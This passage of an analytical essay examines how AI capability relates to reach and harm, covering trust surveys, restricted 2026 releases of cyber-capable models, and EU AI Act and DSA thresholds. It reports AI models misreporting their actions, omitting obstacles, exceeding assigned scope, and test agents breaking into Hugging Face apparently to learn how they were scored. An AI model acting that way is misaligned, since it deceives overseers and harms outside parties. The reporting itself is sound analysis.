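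Most of those actions could do little harm. Only 0.8% seemed impossible to undo, and nearly half were in software engineering, where people can run a program to see whether it works. Anthropic suggests that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking the work can take a lot of effort. That is plausible for careful firms, but people are also tempted to skip checks that take so much effort.

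Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than people give them. As evidence, it cites a test by the research group METR, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That is human working time, so it isn't comparable with 45 minutes of the agent's running time. But if the overhang exists, access can keep growing for some time without any improvement in the models, so its growth will be a poor sign of how capable they are.

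### Less trust and more use

As people have used AI more, their opinions of it have worsened. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, which the accounting firm KPMG helped to fund, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 66% of them regularly used AI on purpose, but only 46% were willing to trust it.

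In 17 of the countries, the researchers could compare the answers with a survey from late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The share of employees who used AI at work had risen from 54% to 67%, though the wording of that question had changed slightly. People's willingness to rely on AI had fallen in most of the 17 countries. In Brazil, the share who were worried about AI rose from half to 75%, and the share who thought its benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% to 44%.

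The models improved enormously in those two years, so on a simple version of the recoupling view, trust should have risen rather than fallen. Gillespie and colleagues think that people learned about AI's limits by using it, including its tendency to make things up. Many people also came to understand the word "AI" differently. In 2022, it might have made them think of a film recommendation or a voice assistant, but by late 2024 it meant a chatbot that could do their job. People can worry more about AI in society while also having more confidence in its answers, and they did rate its technical ability more highly than its safety.

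People seem to rely on AI at work more than their stated trust would suggest. Two in three employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Almost half admitted using it against their employer's rules, including by putting sensitive company information into public tools. These figures are shares of employees, so they don't show what share of AI answers went unchecked. But they do show that surveys of trust are a poor measure of how deeply people rely on AI, since a person can be wary of AI and still paste its answer into a report without checking it.

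People use AI more in countries where they trust it more. In emerging economies, 57% of people trusted AI and 80% used it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. Differences in capability are unlikely to explain this gap, because the leading chatbots are available in most of these countries. People in emerging economies were also more likely to have had AI training and to think current safeguards were adequate.

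### Justified trust and over-reliance

A defender of AI can fairly reply that people should trust better systems more. Nobody checks a pocket calculator, and checking every answer from an assistant that is nearly always right wastes time that could be spent finding more serious mistakes. On this view, a falling catch rate is a sign that people have noticed the improvement. Dell'Acqua's results support this, since the recruiters with the perfect AI did best and would have done even better if they had trusted it completely.

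But people whose trust in a system matches its accuracy may still check it too little, because the errors they miss may harm someone else. Suppose a check costs the user $1 of time and catches any error, and an uncaught error costs the user $20. At an error rate of 10%, a check saves the user $2 on average and is worth making. At 4% it saves only 80 cents, so the user sensibly stops checking. If each uncaught error also costs a customer $30, a check at 4% saves the two of them $2 on average, and stopping does more harm than good. The remedy is to make the user bear more of the customer's loss or to make checking cheaper. A warning that AI makes mistakes would not help, because the user already judges the error rate correctly.

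Over-reliance is a different problem, in which people accept errors that they had good reason to catch. One sign is that they reject correct answers about as often as wrong ones, so their checking adds nothing. Another is that they check a drug dose no more carefully than a restaurant tip. The best test is to lower a system's accuracy without telling its users. If their trust was justified by what they saw, they should soon start checking more, but if it was habit, they will carry on as before. Something similar happens to all ChatGPT users when OpenAI replaces the underlying model, because they bring the trust they formed with the old model to the new one.

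Researchers can't distinguish over-reliance from justified trust using surveys and usage records unless they also know which outputs were wrong. Dell'Acqua knew because he had the applicants' test scores. A company could measure over-reliance by planting harmless errors in a small share of outputs and counting how many its users catch. Airports already test security staff this way, by occasionally adding a false image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real suitcase.

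## Strong models with restricted release, and laws that count users

People can learn how far to trust a system only after its developer lets them use it. In 2026, the developers of several of the strongest models limited who could use them, mostly because the models were so capable. In those cases greater capability reduced reach, the opposite of what recoupling predicts.

### Four releases in 2026

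| Model | Stated reason for the limit | First customers | Access in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | A consortium of technology companies | Its successor, Mythos 5.2, is open only to vetted organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | The same skill, at the top of OpenAI's risk scale | Organisations in a security programme | Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is open to paying users, with strict limits on security work |
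| Gemini 4 Argon (September) | Further safety tests and a head start for defenders | Vetted security partners | Open to developers and subscribers, except for a version with looser security limits |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October) | Exceeding its instructions and misreporting its work | None | Never released |

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a consortium called Project Glasswing, so that members could fix their software before attackers had a similar model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, without selling the model. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. By late November, security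 teams and life scientists could apply for access through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. More organisations have access now than in the spring, but the public still doesn't.

OpenAI released Astra faster. It had delayed the model in August to add safety tests, and in September rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that this rating means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security defenders, got Astra on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to follow within days. OpenAI planned to give the strongest security functions to a group of testers first and to more defenders later. At launch, the ordinary version would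 review code for weaknesses but would not write attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

Since October, OpenAI has widened access to both sets of functions, but through different channels. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a specialised security model that the company introduced for vetted defenders on 5 November. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers could use from the first day.

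Google started with security defenders too. Its Fairwind programme vets organisations and admits only approved teams within them, and partners may not share or resell their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Two weeks after announcing Argon, Google opened it to developers, businesses and paying subscribers, but not to free users, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Finance.ua's *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google tested its safeguards further during those two weeks. Google kept the version with looser security limits inside Fairwind. The programme already had more than 650 partners, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, and Google planned to add hundreds more.

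OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behaviour rather than the risk of criminal misuse. In tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its actions and went beyond its assigned task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI did sell GPT-6.1 Sol, a lighter model of the same generation, so only the weaker of the two reached customers.

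The gap lasted about seven weeks, until GPT-6.2 Astra came out, but a related fault remained. GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol leave obstacles out of their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did, according to OpenAI's safety documents, summarised in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI says it is investigating the cause. Users who rely on such reports may not know that anything went wrong, so they are less likely to catch other faults.

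### One model, two audiences

These restrictions apply more to particular functions than to whole models. Anthropic sells the model behind Mythos 5.2 to a wider public as Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or weaken its answers on risky subjects. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so users seem to lose little outside the risky subjects. Price limits the use of many frontier models, but Mythos 5.2 costs the same per token as GPT-6.2 Astra, and vetting is the main limit on its use.

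General capability can therefore keep spreading while one dangerous skill stays with a few hundred organisations. This counts against a simple version of the average claim, in which a more capable system has more reach in everything it can do. It helps the optimists in another way, because reach stays low where severity is highest. But reach stays low there because a company limited access, whereas the recoupling argument was supposed to work through users' choices.

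The safeguards also have to hold. The number of people who can use a restricted function is roughly

vetted users + public users × share who get past the safeguards

A low failure rate for safeguards is less reassuring when users are trying to cause the failure. If one in a million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million paying users got past the safeguards, that would be about 100 people, fewer than the number of organisations in Fairwind. But those 100 people would include a much larger share of attackers than Fairwind's vetted users, who are mostly trying to repair software.

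In early tests, the GPT-6.2 models resisted such attempts less well than GPT-6 Astra, Infobae reports. OpenAI responded by adjusting which requests the models refuse. It had also tightened the default limits on risky security requests, and it concedes that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for some permitted security work. The public version therefore became less helpful with security even though the models had improved at it. Recoupling does not account for a developer that deliberately makes its product less useful.

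Cheaper models can catch up quickly. OpenAI tested its models on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and the engine that runs its web code. GPT-6.2 Astra managed to run code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as a model for everyday work, managed 50.5% at a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's price. On this one test, an everyday model was well ahead of the flagship that OpenAI had released in stages eleven weeks earlier. (In a separate evaluation, no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.)

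### How long a restriction can last

A company controls access only to its own model. Once a rival releases an equally capable open model, nobody can take it back or stop people from removing its safeguards. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that lag applied to hacking, open models would have matched Mythos Preview by about August 2026, but Anthropic was still vetting customers in late November.

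But Epoch's figure is an average over general capability, so it may be a poor guide to one skill. Open developers may put less effort into security work than into chat or ordinary programming, which would lengthen the lag. They could also shorten it by training on a narrow set of security tasks. Even with equal models, a company like Anthropic may have better tools and more computing power for running many attempts at once. Four months is a reasonable starting guess for planning, but a given attack could become possible earlier or later.

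A delay can still prevent harm if defenders use it. Google gives this as the purpose of Fairwind. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes early access for governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services, so that they can build defences before new threats arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders repair a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. After t months the share still open is

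0.8^t

Two weeks of exclusive access would then close about 11% of the flaws, and four months about 59%. The true rate would depend on how fast organisations install repairs, which often takes longer than finding the flaws. A hospital that waits a year to update its computers, for example, gains little from a four-month head start. New software also keeps adding flaws.

### Competition and restraint

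Companies mostly restrict their models voluntarily, and they have strong reasons to stop. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that users complained when OpenAI released Astra in stages, and that Altman apologised and promised broader access soon. Security professionals also want fewer limits. Many had found that the leading models refused their requests, and in August OpenAI offered vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports. The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* says Google's wider release of Argon aimed to regain ground lost to OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's planned stock market debut.

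The 2026 record suggests that competition weakens some limits faster than others. Google and OpenAI opened their models to paying customers within weeks of the first release, but all three companies still restrict the most dangerous security functions. This makes commercial sense because millions of customers would leave for a rival that offered better help with spreadsheets, while comparatively few need a model that can write working attacks, and a company can vet many of those and give them access.

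OpenAI also gave something up when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during this contest, and again when it made the next version less useful for legitimate security work. These decisions are evidence against the view that companies always release whatever they can. They don't show that OpenAI would keep holding back if it were losing many customers, because it had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime.

Governments have also limited some releases. Export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations after the US government approved it. When OpenAI first previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, it restricted access under a government process. OpenAI said this process should not "become the long-term default", but accepted it as the best route to a broad release within weeks. Governments can therefore delay a model that its developer wants to sell, but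 developers are already pressing to keep such delays short.

Restraint by most companies may not be enough to contain a dangerous skill. Suppose five developers each have a model with the same dangerous skill, and each has a 90% chance of keeping it restricted for a year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The decisions are probably not independent, because rivals watch one another. One company's restraint may encourage the others to hold back, or one release may persuade them that holding back is pointless.

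### A break-in during a test

Restricting who may buy a model does not prevent harm that the model does before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls the attack embarrassing for OpenAI. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

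These agents had skill and a way to reach outside computers, and they did harm without any member of the public having to use them. Hugging Face was not their customer and had not chosen to trust them. Among the most capable systems, then, harm can grow with capability even without a mass audience, and the optimists' link between capability and harm may hold for a reason they did not have in mind.

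The formula for total harm still works, but only if N counts everyone the system affects. If N counted only users, it and the calculated harm would be close to zero here, because the interactions that mattered were between the agents and another company's computers. An agent may take thousands of actions for one person, and each action can affect strangers, so a user count becomes a poorer measure of reach as systems act more on their own.

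One attack is not enough to estimate a failure rate. The agents were also in a security test meant to show the worst a model can do, so ordinary use could be much safer. But it was not the only such incident. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that models under test got into outside systems, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), and Rai mentions an Australian health database that an experimental OpenAI model accessed. OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable models, then resumed it with their internet access cut off. That reduces reach in the sense that matters here, by limiting which systems a model can access rather than how many people may use it.

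The incident also complicates the case for iterative deployment, because a serious failure came before there was any release to learn from.

### Capability in the AI Act

The European Union regulates capability and reach through different laws. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts from capability, defining *systemic risk* as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products and services built on the models.

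Regulators can't easily measure all this in advance, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. Training computation is a crude proxy for capability, since better methods can produce the same ability with less of it, but a developer knows the figure before anyone has used the model. User numbers only become available after release, which would be too late for a model like Mythos Preview.

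The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model that falls below this line. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and degree of autonomy. Two of the criteria concern reach. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Act presumes if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The other is the number of registered end users, which has no fixed threshold.

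It is unclear how far the Act covers the critics' example of a weak model with a billion users. The Commission can designate a model whose impact, rather than capability, matches that of the most advanced models, which seems to cover the example. But the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to high-impact capabilities, and a company with a popular but mediocre model could argue that its model has none.

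### Users in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and search engines, applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The threshold does not depend on capability. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission applied it to ChatGPT, the discussion site Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

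ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive this status. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, three and a half times the threshold of 45 million, while Roblox only just qualified with 46.6 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It will have to assess and reduce risks, including those to minors, elections, and users' physical and mental well-being. It will also have to pay for a yearly outside audit and give vetted researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. The Commission can withdraw the status if a service stays below 45 million users for a year, regardless of how capable it is.

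These duties are suited to detecting the small, widespread failures that worry the critics. A researcher with data on many conversations might find a slight influence on users' opinions that no single user would notice. There is no evidence yet on whether this works, because the first risk reports are due after the January deadline.

The DSA covers ChatGPT only because it can search the web. Business Standard reports in *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* that the Commission regards it as a "hybrid service" that answers prompts and also searches. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the search users are only some of ChatGPT's audience. A chatbot with as many users but no web search might fall outside the rules, even though a conversation about someone's health or despair can be harmful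 without any search.

The AI Act and the DSA can apply to the same company, and Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* warns that their duties do not correspond neatly. Together they cover a wide range of systems. Mythos 5.2 is available only to a small set of vetted customers, so it has far too few users to meet the DSA threshold, but its capability makes it the kind of model the AI Act is aimed at. Google's AI Overviews may use a modest model, but they appear inside Google Search, which the Commission designated under the DSA in 2023.

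Apple's notification summaries are harder to place. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per parameter for each token of training text. For a model with three billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), that gives

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^23

or less than 4% of the AI Act's threshold. A feature that shortens messages on a phone is also neither a search engine nor, in any obvious sense, an online platform. Unless the Commission designated the model because of its many users, the feature would probably fall outside the strictest rules of both laws.
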